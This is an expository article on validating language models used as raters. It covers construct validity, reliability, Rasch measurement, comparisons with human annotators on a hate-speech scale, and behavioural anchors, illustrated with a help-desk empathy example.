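# Validating language models as raters: construct validity, behavioural anchors and multitrait-multimethod comparison with human raters

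## What it means to use a language model as a measuring instrument

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, called the prompt. Researchers and companies also use these models as raters to grade essays, code interview transcripts, sort social media posts and compare the answers of other models. Much of the literature calls a model in this role an "LLM judge". A model used this way is a measuring instrument, so its scores need the kind of evidence that psychologists and educational testers require for questionnaires, examinations and human raters.

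Suppose a company has 1,000 replies that its help desk sent to customers. A language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and empathy, and two human raters score a random 200 of the replies on the same scales. The model gives one reply a 4 for empathy. The company would like to conclude that this reply shows a good deal of empathy, and more than a reply with a 2. It needs to justify that conclusion, because the model could have given the same 4 in response to a sentence that acknowledged the customer's frustration, the reply's length or a stock apology.

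### Construct, rater and reliability

Empathy in this example is a construct, a property that the score should reflect but that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people" that is reflected in test performance. The same reasoning applies here, although the attribute belongs to a reply. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) includes the quality of artistic products among the things that scores can describe.

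The rater is the person or system that assigns the score. When a language model is used, the rater includes the model, its prompt, its answer format and the rule that turns its output into a number. The definition is this broad because small changes to any of these can change the results greatly. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the construct, the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model on typical business-research tasks, and the labels shifted by 12 to 85 percentage points. A company that rewrites its prompt for scoring empathy in effect has a new rater, and evidence about the old one may not apply.

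Reliability is how far scores repeat when someone repeats the measurement. Classical test theory splits each observed score into a true score, the average over endless repetitions, and a random error. As *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* sets out, reliability is then a ratio of variances (variance being a measure of spread):

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

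If the empathy scores have a variance of 1.0 and random error accounts for 0.2 of it, reliability is 0.8. Researchers choose what counts as a repetition, such as running the same prompt again, rewording it or switching to another model. A rater's scores can be consistent across one kind of repetition and vary widely across another.

A reliability figure describes the items (the things the rater scores, here the replies) as well as the rater, because the ratio depends on true differences among the items. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had built the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct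 ones. A perfect scorer would also get about 0.52, so the figure does not show that the model scored poorly. In simulations with the model's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Similarly, if nearly all the help-desk replies were equally warm, a low coefficient would not prove that the rater was poor.

High reliability does not show that an instrument is valid either. A program that scored empathy by counting words would give identical results on every run, but it would be measuring length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the same point about model judges. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

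### A network of expected relations

Validation is fairly simple when everyone agrees on the outcome to predict. An employer who uses a test to pick machine operators can compare the scores with later output. Empathy has no such agreed outcome. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that the investigator should instead state what the construct ought to be related to, and then check whether the scores fit those expectations. They called the interlocking set of expected relations a nomological network. The relations may link two observable quantities, a construct and something observable, or two constructs, but some of them must involve something observable.

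"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives a hypothetical example in which a test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, that correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another possible explanation is that it measures academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The negligible correlations matter as much as the substantial ones because they are evidence against the ambition explanation.

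A first sketch of such a network for the invented help desk might include these predictions. Empathy scores should rise when an editor adds a sentence that recognises the customer's difficulty, but stay the same when the editor adds technical detail of equal length. Customers who received high-scoring replies should more often report that the company listened to them. The model's empathy scores should also track the human raters' empathy scores more closely than the human raters' clarity scores. If one prediction fails, the cause is uncertain. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when two tests of one construct correlate less than expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory. If predictions fail repeatedly, however, they held that no one can go on claiming that the test reflects the construct.

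The network also has to be public. If one investigator uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the second may conclude from the same data that a test works while the first concludes that it does not. Managers can disagree about empathy in the same way. One may count a quick, working fix as empathetic, while another looks only for words about the customer's feelings.

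Cronbach and Meehl discussed the many studies of their time that measured a person's empathy by how well that person predicted the questionnaire answers of someone they had briefly observed. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the predictor tended to see people in general, so they were not evidence of sensitivity to a particular person. A model rater can have a similar problem. If it gives a 4 to almost every reply, it will often match a lenient human rater even if its ratings reflect nothing about the individual replies.

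### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, held that validity is a property of the meaning of scores and not of the test as such. On this view "the model is a valid empathy rater" is an incomplete statement. The same scores might support choosing replies to discuss in staff training, and fall well short of supporting decisions about one employee's pay. Messick listed six aspects of construct validity, each with its own evidence:

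- Content evidence concerns whether the assessment is relevant to the construct and covers its important parts.
- Substantive evidence concerns the process behind the responses, and for a rater this includes whether it applies the stated criteria at all.
- Structural evidence bears on whether the scoring rule fits the construct's internal make-up, for instance whether accuracy, clarity and empathy belong in one total.
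- Evidence of generalizability shows how far the scores keep their meaning across groups, settings and tasks, and also across occasions and raters.
- External evidence comes from relations with other measures and outcomes, including convergent validity (different methods agree on one trait) and discriminant validity (scores for different traits stay suitably distinct).
- Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people use the scores, especially harm that stems from faults in the measurement.

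Messick did not require every form of evidence for every use, but he did require a compelling argument where some was missing. His article also names two ways any assessment can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the measure is too narrow. For example, an empathy prompt that covers only apologies will miss an agent who noticed that a customer was in a hurry. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ consistently because of something other than the construct, such as length or polished grammar. Reliability checks don't detect these differences because they are consistent.

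Later writers have divided construct validity differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), on model judges, uses Jacobs and Wallach's scheme of seven dimensions, including "predictive validity" and "hypothesis validity". Both would fall mainly under Messick's external evidence, so different labels need not require different studies.

### Correlation and the correction for unreliability

Much of this evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. At 1, the two sets rise together along an exact straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. Correlation does not measure whether the scores are at the same level. A model that scored every reply exactly one point lower than the human raters did would correlate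 perfectly with them but never give the same score, so a comparison of raters also needs statistics of agreement.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, and Cronbach and Meehl used it to put rough limits on validity. Suppose that creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. This conclusion depends on the definition, so a correlation between empathy scores and reply length does not prove contamination if empathetic replies really are longer.

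Random error pulls correlations towards zero, because a noisy score cannot track anything closely. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Here r(observed) is the correlation in the data, rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, and r(true) estimates the correlation between their true scores. Suppose that on the 200 shared help-desk replies the model's empathy scores correlate 0.60 with the average of the two human ratings, that this average has a reliability of 0.80, and that the model's scores have a reliability of 0.95. Then

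r(true) = 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.60 / 0.87 = 0.69

Noise accounts for part of the gap between 0.60 and 1, but not most of it. Even with error-free scores, the model and the human raters would rank the replies by somewhat different qualities. In the short technical note *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker describes the proper use of the correction as helping to show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two measures really differ. The correction does not improve the scores themselves.

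The answer also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. If the 0.95 came from running one prompt several times, it leaves out the effect of rewording the prompt. If the reliability including that effect is 0.70, the same data give 0.80.

Small samples and noisy measures make the correction unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation with values typical of laboratory tests of self-control. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72. Schumacker treats a value above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random, and advises reporting it as 1.0. But the simulation closely followed the correction's assumptions, so chance alone can also produce values above 1. Correlated errors would do more harm in the help-desk case, because the formula assumes that the errors of the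 two measures are independent. If the model and the human raters both favour long replies, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

### Human ratings as another fallible method

Most essay-scoring studies roughly treat the human scores as the truth and the model's distance from them as its error, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of such studies that also points out that human raters vary and disagree. Cronbach and Meehl had already objected to this practice. Their example was a test that counts the dots in a patient's copy of a figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's rating as the standard. The psychiatrist might have called a patient rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than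 counting dots. If the test scores and the psychiatrist's ratings correlate, the fair conclusion is that both reflect some common factor.

Experts agree on some aspects of empathy much more than on others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) had three experts rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions from four frameworks. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question, with a median of 0.58. It was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it tried to explore the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. The questions themselves seem to cause much of the disagreement, since the model also tended to agree poorly with experts where experts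 agreed poorly with each other. A company that asks its raters simply to rate "empathy" is probably asking for one of the more difficult ratings.

A model can look better than human raters when its agreement with their average is compared with their agreement with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two clinically trained experts agreed with each other at 0.40 on one construct, while two models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The study warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts, since an average contains less of each person's idiosyncrasy and is easier to match.

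Human ratings are still necessary. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their own sense of hot and cold. They came to trust thermometers over that sense only later, when observers agreed closely on the readings, measured melting points were nearly constant, and a theory explained why mercury expands with heat. A language model that disagrees with human raters about empathy might in principle be the better instrument, but showing this would take similar support beyond the disagreement itself.

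Agreement with human raters is one kind of evidence for validity, and often the only kind reported. Low, Mair and colleagues, in *Text Psychometrics*, found that psychological studies of text-scoring programs mainly report how well the programs predict human labels, a standard that few would accept for a questionnaire. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, say that the usual final step with model judges is to correlate their ratings with some reference measure, which they object captures only one aspect of validity. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence still. *Stable Personas* (2026), in which three models rated narratives for signs of ADHD, notes that consistent ratings may come from biases that the models share. The study therefore added human experts, whose ratings closely matched the models' average (0.95), but on only 20 narratives and with an interval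 from 0.57 to 0.99.

### The model as rater and the model as test-taker

A separate literature covers the construct validity of tests that language models take. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asks whether a high score on a set of mathematics problems shows a general ability to do mathematics. The construct there is a property of the model, whereas when a model scores help-desk replies, the construct is a property of the replies. A model's high marks on an empathy test would therefore not show that it rates other people's empathy well.

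Some studies use language models as both subjects and raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) studied 25 models and had both people and a panel of model judges rate samples of their behaviour. On the 300 samples that both groups rated, the correlation between the average human rating and the average model rating ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, even though the samples were selected in a way that widened the range of scores and so favoured agreement. Because the correlation for deference is weak, a mismatch between a model's description of itself and its rated deference may be due to a problem with the ratings.

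### The order of the work

The validation of a model rater such as the one at the invented help desk can proceed in this order:

1. Define the construct and set it out as a series of levels.
2. Write behavioural anchors, concrete examples that fix the meaning of each point on the scale, and check that the model uses them.
3. Collect human ratings for the calibration slice, the 200 replies that both the human raters and the model score.
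4. Compare the model's scores with the human ones.
5. Work out how much of a score comes from the reply and how much from the choice of model and prompt.
6. Check that accuracy, clarity and empathy stay as distinct in the scores as they should be.
7. Alter replies in controlled ways to find out what the score responds to.
8. Use the human ratings to correct the model's scores, and repeat the checks when the model, the prompt or the replies change.

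## Setting out the construct as an ordered scale

A construct map represents a construct, such as empathy, as a line from one extreme to the other, divided into a few levels, with a description of what an observer would see at each. With the map, raters can see what a more empathetic reply looks like, which the word "empathy" alone does not specify. Mark Wilson, a measurement specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the map the first of four steps in building an instrument. *Construct Modeling*, the opening chapter of his book *Constructing Measures* (2005), illustrates the steps with a high-school chemistry course.

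### Wilson's four steps

The chemistry course has a construct map for students' understanding of matter. Students at the lowest of its five levels describe what they can observe, such as the difference between a gas and a solid. At the second level they represent matter with chemical symbols and definitions, and at the third they relate these ideas to one another. At the two highest levels, they make predictions and combine models. Wilson treats the construct as continuous, so a student can be anywhere between two levels. A construct with several dimensions needs a separate map for each dimension.

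The second step is to write questions or tasks that bring out the construct. Wilson calls these "items", but on a rater's form they are the rating questions. In one chemistry task, students explain why two liquids with the same molecular formula smell different.

The third step defines the outcome space, the categories into which a rater sorts responses and the score for each. One student wrote that the liquids smell different because their molecules have different structures despite sharing a formula. The course's scoring guide places this answer at level 2 because it cites a correct principle without connecting structure with smell, which level 3 requires. Wilson notes that the rater may be software.

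The fourth step, the measurement model, converts the scores into locations on the map. In the book's second edition, Wilson calls this step the Wright map, after a chart that places the questions and the people or texts being measured along the same line. Developers then compare the results with the map they started from, revise what did not work and repeat the steps.

Wilson assumes that the construct causes the responses, and the measurer reasons backwards from the responses to the construct. The analysis does not prove this assumption. When the rater is a model, the assumption needs separate tests, because the length of a reply could cause the score instead of the construct.

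The method also works outside school achievement. In *Sense of Belonging in Science*, Morell, Xue and colleagues (2026) used it for a survey of high-school students, with five levels running from "rejected" to "full" and each answer option tied to one level. They dropped a seemingly relevant question about a science teacher's opinion of the student because it did not separate the levels. Students with a strong sense of belonging answered it in different ways, and some said that their answer would depend on the teacher.

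### A construct map for empathy

For the invented help desk, a first map of empathy might look like this, with the highest level at the top:

| Level | What the reply does | Rating question that separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Responsive | Fits the help to the customer's own difficulty, for example with a workaround that meets a deadline | Does the reply fit the help to this customer's difficulty? |
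| 4. Specific | Names the customer's own difficulty | Does the reply name this customer's difficulty? |
| 3. General | Acknowledges in general terms that the customer has had trouble | Does the reply acknowledge that the customer has had trouble? |
| 2. Impersonal | Deals politely with the request and leaves out how the problem affects the customer | Is the reply free of blame and belittling? |
| 1. Dismissive | Blames the customer or belittles the problem | |

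On this map, a quick, working fix with no sign of attention to the customer belongs at level 2, which settles one dispute among the managers. The top level is the weakest part. It rewards useful help as well as understanding, so it may overlap with accuracy. A good agent might also arrange everything around a customer's deadline without mentioning it, and so meet the description of level 5 but not level 4. The company can find out how often this happens if raters answer all four questions instead of giving a single score from 1 to 5. The exact wording of the scale points is a separate task.

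### The many-facet Rasch model

Rasch models are a family of measurement models named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. John Michael Linacre's many-facet version adds a term for the rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that rater j puts item n in category k on rating question i, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below. The left side is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher of two neighbouring answers. Four terms determine it:

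- θ_n is the item's location on the construct, here how empathetic the reply is.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the rating question. A reply needs more empathy to get a "yes" on a difficult question than on an easy one.
- α_j is the severity of the rater.
- τ_k is the threshold for category k, the extra hurdle between that category and the one below it.

All four share one unit, the logit. Adding one logit to the right side multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

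Suppose that a reply has a location of 1.0, that the question about naming the customer's difficulty has a difficulty of 0.5, and that the rater's severity is 0.3. The first three terms then come to 0.2. Let the possible answers be "no" (0), "partly" (1) and "fully" (2), with thresholds of −1 and 1. Then

log(P₁ / P₀) = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so P₁ = 3.32 × P₀

log(P₂ / P₁) = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so P₂ = 0.45 × P₁ = 1.49 × P₀

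The three probabilities add up to 1, so P₀ = 1 / (1 + 3.32 + 1.49) = 0.17, P₁ = 0.57 and P₂ = 0.26. For a rater one logit more severe, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.08 for "fully". The two raters will often disagree about this reply even though both are responding to the same amount of empathy.

Software estimates all these quantities from the ratings. It can distinguish a severe rater from a poor batch of replies only if the raters have scored some of the same items. The help desk meets this condition because the model and both human raters score the same 200 replies.

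### How the fitted difficulties test the map

The map predicts an order for the four rating questions, from the easy one about blame to the hard one about fitting the help. If their fitted difficulties were −2.1, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the order would support the map. If the last two swapped places, it would be easier for replies to fit the help to the difficulty than to name it, and the company would have to revise the map or the questions. The spacing is informative too. Morell and colleagues found clear gaps between the levels on their scale, but the "emergent" level covered a shorter stretch than the others.

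Correctly predicting the order is only modest evidence, because four questions have just 24 possible orders and one correct prediction is not very surprising. Reply length could also produce this order, since a longer reply has more room to do each thing on the list.

The test also requires the questions to keep the same order of difficulty for every reply. Rasch models ensure this by giving all the questions the same slope, which describes how sharply the chance of a "yes" rises with the construct. Many other item response models, the wider class of models that link answers to a location on a scale, give each question its own slope, so the order can change. Suppose that question A has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, while question B has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A reply at −1 has a 27% chance of a "yes" on A and a 5% chance on B, so B is harder. A reply at 2 has chances of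 88% and 95%, so B is easier. Wilson (2003), in *On Choosing a Model for Measuring*, compares this to a map on which Corsica moves south of Sardinia as the traveller goes from Rome to Naples.

Under this restriction, Rasch analysts keep the model when the data fit it poorly and treat the misfit as a sign of trouble with a question, a rater or the construct, whereas statisticians generally look for a model that fits the data. One common check is infit, which compares how unexpected the answers are with how unexpected the model predicts they will be. Its expected value is 1, and Morell and colleagues accepted values from 0.75 to 1.33. Higher values point to erratic answers, and lower ones to answers that are more regular than the model predicts.

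### The objection about data that do not fit

The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected that Rasch's followers put the model first, want data "constructed or modified to satisfy the model's assumptions", and discard whatever contradicts them. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, reply that every researcher shapes data by choosing what to ask, and that analysts should study misfitting answers as possible clues to something new. They also defend the fixed order of difficulty, because without it we could say that division is harder than addition only "for people at such-and-such ability level".

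Wilson's defence is more practical. There are many more possible questions than sound constructs, so a developer can replace faulty questions, and deleting them is already standard practice in test development. The choice of model may hardly change the scores. One reviewer of Wilson's paper reported that scores from the two kinds of model correlate at about 0.98. But the choice does affect whether the questions have a stable order that a map can describe.

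These replies work well when a question is badly written, but they are less convincing when the misfit comes from a real part of the construct. If the question about fitting the help behaved unlike the other three, the company could delete it and get a tidier scale, but the scale would then measure only acknowledgement. Messick calls this problem construct underrepresentation. Good fit does not prove that a scale has only one dimension either. Goldstein pointed out that questions drawn from two different dimensions can appear to fit a one-dimensional model, and Linacre agrees and recommends routinely checking for further dimensions.

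### What disordered thresholds mean

The thresholds in the worked example rise from −1 to 1. If they were reversed, to 1 and −1, analysts would call them disordered. The same reply would then get "no" with a probability of 0.34, "partly" with 0.15 and "fully" with 0.51, and no reply anywhere on the scale would have "partly" as its most likely answer.

Specialists disagree about how serious disordered thresholds are. *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a page by Linacre in the Winsteps manual, gives the example of 1,000 people who stand exactly at the boundary between the lowest of three categories and the two above it. Half of them fall in the lowest category. If 490 of the rest fall in the middle category and 10 in the top one, the thresholds are about 0.0 and 3.9. If 10 fall in the middle category and 490 in the top one, the thresholds are about 3.9 and −3.9. The second set is disordered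 because the middle category is narrow and few people fall in it, yet the data fit the model perfectly. *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) also concludes that disorder is not necessarily evidence of a problem.

Others treat disordered thresholds as a fault and merge categories until the thresholds are in order. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* describes both views, and adds that disorder can also arise when answers to different questions depend on one another or when the scale mixes several dimensions. Categories numbered in the wrong order are a different problem, and *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* recommends using fit statistics to find them. A developer who sees disordered thresholds should therefore first count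 how often raters used each category.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The fullest comparison of human and model raters on one ordered scale uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built it from 50,070 comments on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Their construct map has eight levels: supportive speech, counterspeech, neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They recruited 11,143 annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer ten questions about the comments, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, attack or defence, and whether the comment was hate speech.

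Each annotator received 26 comments, six of them from a small reference set that all the annotators drew on. Each of the other comments went to at least four annotators. These overlaps linked all the annotators into one network, which made it possible to estimate each annotator's severity. The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94. Kennedy and colleagues take this to mean that the scale can separate five or six groups of comments, fewer than the eight levels on their map.

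They did not require annotators to agree. A severe annotator and a lenient one should give different answers to the same question about the same comment, and the model allows for this if each is consistent. They used fit statistics and other indicators to remove annotators who seemed to give poor-quality labels. They also acknowledged that several raters can agree on a biased assessment.

### Nine language models on the same scale

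In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) prompted nine language models with the same ten questions in their original wording. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They rated a reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and a larger set of 5,990 comments on which at least 75% of annotators agreed about the group targeted.

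Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the many-facet model in three ways. The human-only fit used the annotations from the whole corpus. The model-only fit estimated every parameter afresh from the language models' ratings, so the scale depended only on those ratings. In the human-anchored fit, they fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human annotations, and estimated only the language models' severities and the thresholds. This fit places the language models on the human scale as if they were additional annotators.

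#### Similar order, different upper end

The human and model-only scales put the 5,990 comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The questions about respect, insult and attack were also spaced similarly on both. But the questions at the upper end, about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, were much further apart on the model-only scale. Dehumanisation also ranked higher in difficulty on that scale than on the human one, and the general question about hate speech ranked lower. A company could therefore use either scale to rank comments, but a cut-off chosen on one would not apply to the other.

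In the human-anchored analysis, all nine models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally answered yes to the three extreme questions less readily. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65.2% of the human annotators called it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. For a comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models identified violence, but 75% of the humans and only one model identified a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the extreme questions more literally and apply the general label to any negative language near a targeted group, perhaps because of safety training. The genocide question is about calls for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", so the literal interpretation may be better.

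#### Agreement without a working scale

On the model-only scale, the thresholds for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack were in order. Insult and status each had one disordered step, while the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no general order. Yet the models agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.758 on the reference comments, compared with 0.697 for the human annotators.

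Models can agree closely and still have disordered thresholds. If all nine jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point, they agree with one another but leave the categories in between almost empty. The disorder is not unique to models. For the human-only fit, Sachdeva and Boudol had already reduced the questions on status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide and hate speech to two categories to improve the scale. The disordered thresholds are better evidence that five-point answers suit these questions poorly than that the models misunderstood the questions.

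#### Severity

Higher scores here mean more hateful, so a severe rater flags comments less readily, the opposite of what the word may suggest. All nine models were less severe than the median human annotator. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B had one of −0.76. This 0.58-logit difference means that, for the same comment and question, GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. Researchers use the same kind of statistical model to estimate severity in essay scoring.

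Across a larger group of 33 models, severity correlated 0.52 with a general capability index, so more capable models tended to flag less and to be closer to the human median. Sachdeva and Boudol mention changes in training, the spread of reasoning models and finer judgement as possible reasons, but their data do not distinguish between them.

#### Question order and target groups

Severity also depended on how the questions were presented. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the first eight questions, so that the one about genocide came first, most models flagged less. The change was significant only for the four models that ranked lowest on the capability index (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). Their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS). Putting each question in a separate prompt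 had less effect on most models, though MiniMax's severity moved from −0.40 to −1.03.

A further analysis tested whether each model's severity changed with the group that a comment targeted. Across nine models and 14 groups, 82 of the 126 terms were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 at the loosest level the study marks (0.1). All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally flagged less readily and the less capable ones more readily.

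Since the analysis uses the human scores as its baseline, some of these differences may come from the human annotators. The large sample also makes small effects statistically significant. But if a model is lenient about one group and severe about another, subtracting its average severity from every score leaves both errors in place. The study covers one mainly English corpus and collected one answer per model for each comment, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

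### Who should set the scale

Sachdeva and Boudol treat the choice between a human and a model scale as part of the design of an evaluation. The case for human calibration is strongest when the scores are meant to describe people or their perceptions. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, show what can go wrong without it. They had a language model answer a digital skills questionnaire as 1,300 invented people and compared its answers with those of 6,245 Korean adults. The model was a simulated respondent, not a rater, but the developer faces the same decision about categories.

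The model's answers were internally consistent, with a coefficient of about 0.94, but only 0.2–0.3% of them fell in the lowest category. Among the adults, the figure was 13.7% for mobile devices and 21.5% for computers. A developer with only the model's data would have merged the two lowest categories. In the human data, that merger would have given 25.8% of people the same minimum score on the computer scale. Changing the prompt did not produce the missing low answers.

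At the invented help desk, empathy concerns how a reply comes across to a customer, so the company should use human ratings to set the scale and then place the model on it. With two human raters and 200 replies, that scale will be far less precise than one built on 11,143 annotators. The company should still run the model-only fit as a check. If the question about fitting the help were much harder for the model than for the human raters, someone would need to read the replies on which they differed, because the model may be applying the question as written while the human raters give credit for a friendly tone.

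## Writing behavioural anchors and checking that the model uses them

The construct map describes each level of empathy only in general terms. Behavioural anchors add a concrete, observable example for each point on the scale. Psychologists call a scale with such anchors a behaviourally anchored rating scale, or BARS. Camuffo and colleagues argue that language models need anchors for much the same reason people do. Without them, a model may score a surface feature, such as fluency or promotional language, instead of the construct. Anchors have had mixed results with both human raters and models, so anyone who writes them should also check that they affect the scores.

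### Smith and Kendall's procedure

The psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall published the standard method for writing anchors in 1963, in work on how head nurses rate other nurses. They took the examples from people who knew the job, and kept only those that other people understood in the same way. At the invented help desk, the steps would be:

1. Collect incidents. Experienced agents and supervisors describe specific things that they have seen in replies, both good and bad. "The agent asked for an order number that the customer had already given" is an incident. "The agent was careless" is only a verdict.
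2. Sort the incidents into traits. The same group assigns each incident to accuracy, clarity or empathy.
3. Have a second group sort them again. These people see the incidents in random order, with definitions of the three traits but without the first group's answers. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, by analogy with checking a translation by translating it back.
4. Keep the incidents that return to their original trait. Suppose that the first group filed "gave the fix in three numbered steps" under empathy, because it spares a frustrated customer some effort. If only 45% of the second group agree and the company has set a cut-off of 80%, the incident goes. If most of a trait's incidents go, the trait itself needs a clearer definition.
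5. Scale the remaining incidents. Several judges rate how much empathy each one shows, from 1 to 5. An incident with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 can anchor level 4. One with ratings of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 has no clear place on the scale, so the company drops it.

The company then puts one or two of the surviving incidents at each level and keeps the rest to test the model. It can also give the model the second sorting task. If the model sorts many incidents into clarity that people sort into empathy, it distinguishes the traits differently than people do, and better examples of each score may not fix that.

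### What anchors did for human raters

Anchors have helped human raters less than this careful procedure might suggest. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a Smith–Kendall scale with a plain numeric one. With the anchored scale, raters agreed slightly better and felt slightly more confident, but they were more lenient and distinguished less well between the people they rated. The anchored scale came from another workplace, so its users had not helped to write it and some anchors may not have suited their work. Anchors that a company copies from someone else's prompt may also not suit its work.

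In many of the early comparisons, students rated their teachers, and *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* counts only a handful of sound comparisons in which managers rated their staff. In 1980 the psychologists Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed decades of research on rating formats, concluded that format made little difference, and proposed a moratorium on such studies.

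Well-made anchors do not guarantee agreement either. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, by Liu, McNeney and colleagues, describes a study at Amazon in which four psychologists drafted anchored scales for interpersonal and decision-making skills and six others reviewed them. The 40 raters received three hours of training and then practised for four weeks. A single rater's reliability was still only 0.21 to 0.29. All the people rated had recently passed the company's selection process, so they may have differed little, which would lower reliability. The study had no comparison group without anchors, so the anchors may still have helped.

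### Five anchors for empathy

Suppose a customer writes to the invented help desk, "The invoice export keeps failing and my tax return is due tonight." The table shows two sets of anchors for scoring the agent's reply. The adjectives are the poor version because the rater has to decide what "very empathetic" means, which the scale should define. The behavioural anchors follow the levels of the construct map, and each comes with a near miss, a reply that looks as if it belongs at that level but does not.

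| Score | Adjective | Behavioural anchor | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Extremely empathetic | Fits the help to the customer's own difficulty: "Your return is due tonight, so I've attached your invoices as a spreadsheet." | "I know your return is due tonight. We'll repair the export next week." Scores 4, because it names the deadline but does nothing about it. |
| 4 | Very empathetic | Names the customer's own difficulty: "A failed export is the last thing you need on the night your return is due. Please reinstall the app." | "I'm so terribly sorry, I completely understand how stressful this must be. Please reinstall the app." Scores 3, because it would suit any customer. |
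| 3 | Moderately empathetic | Acknowledges trouble in general terms: "Sorry for the trouble. Please reinstall the app." | "Thanks for your patience. Please reinstall the app." Scores 2, because it is courteous but acknowledges no trouble. |
| 2 | Slightly empathetic | Deals politely with the request and nothing else: "Please reinstall the app and try again." | "Please reinstall the app. The export works for customers who follow the guide." Scores 1, because it blames the customer. |
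| 1 | Not empathetic | Blames the customer or belittles the problem: "You shouldn't have left this until the last day." | "The export failed because your app is out of date. Update it." Scores 2, because it is curt but gives a cause without blame. |

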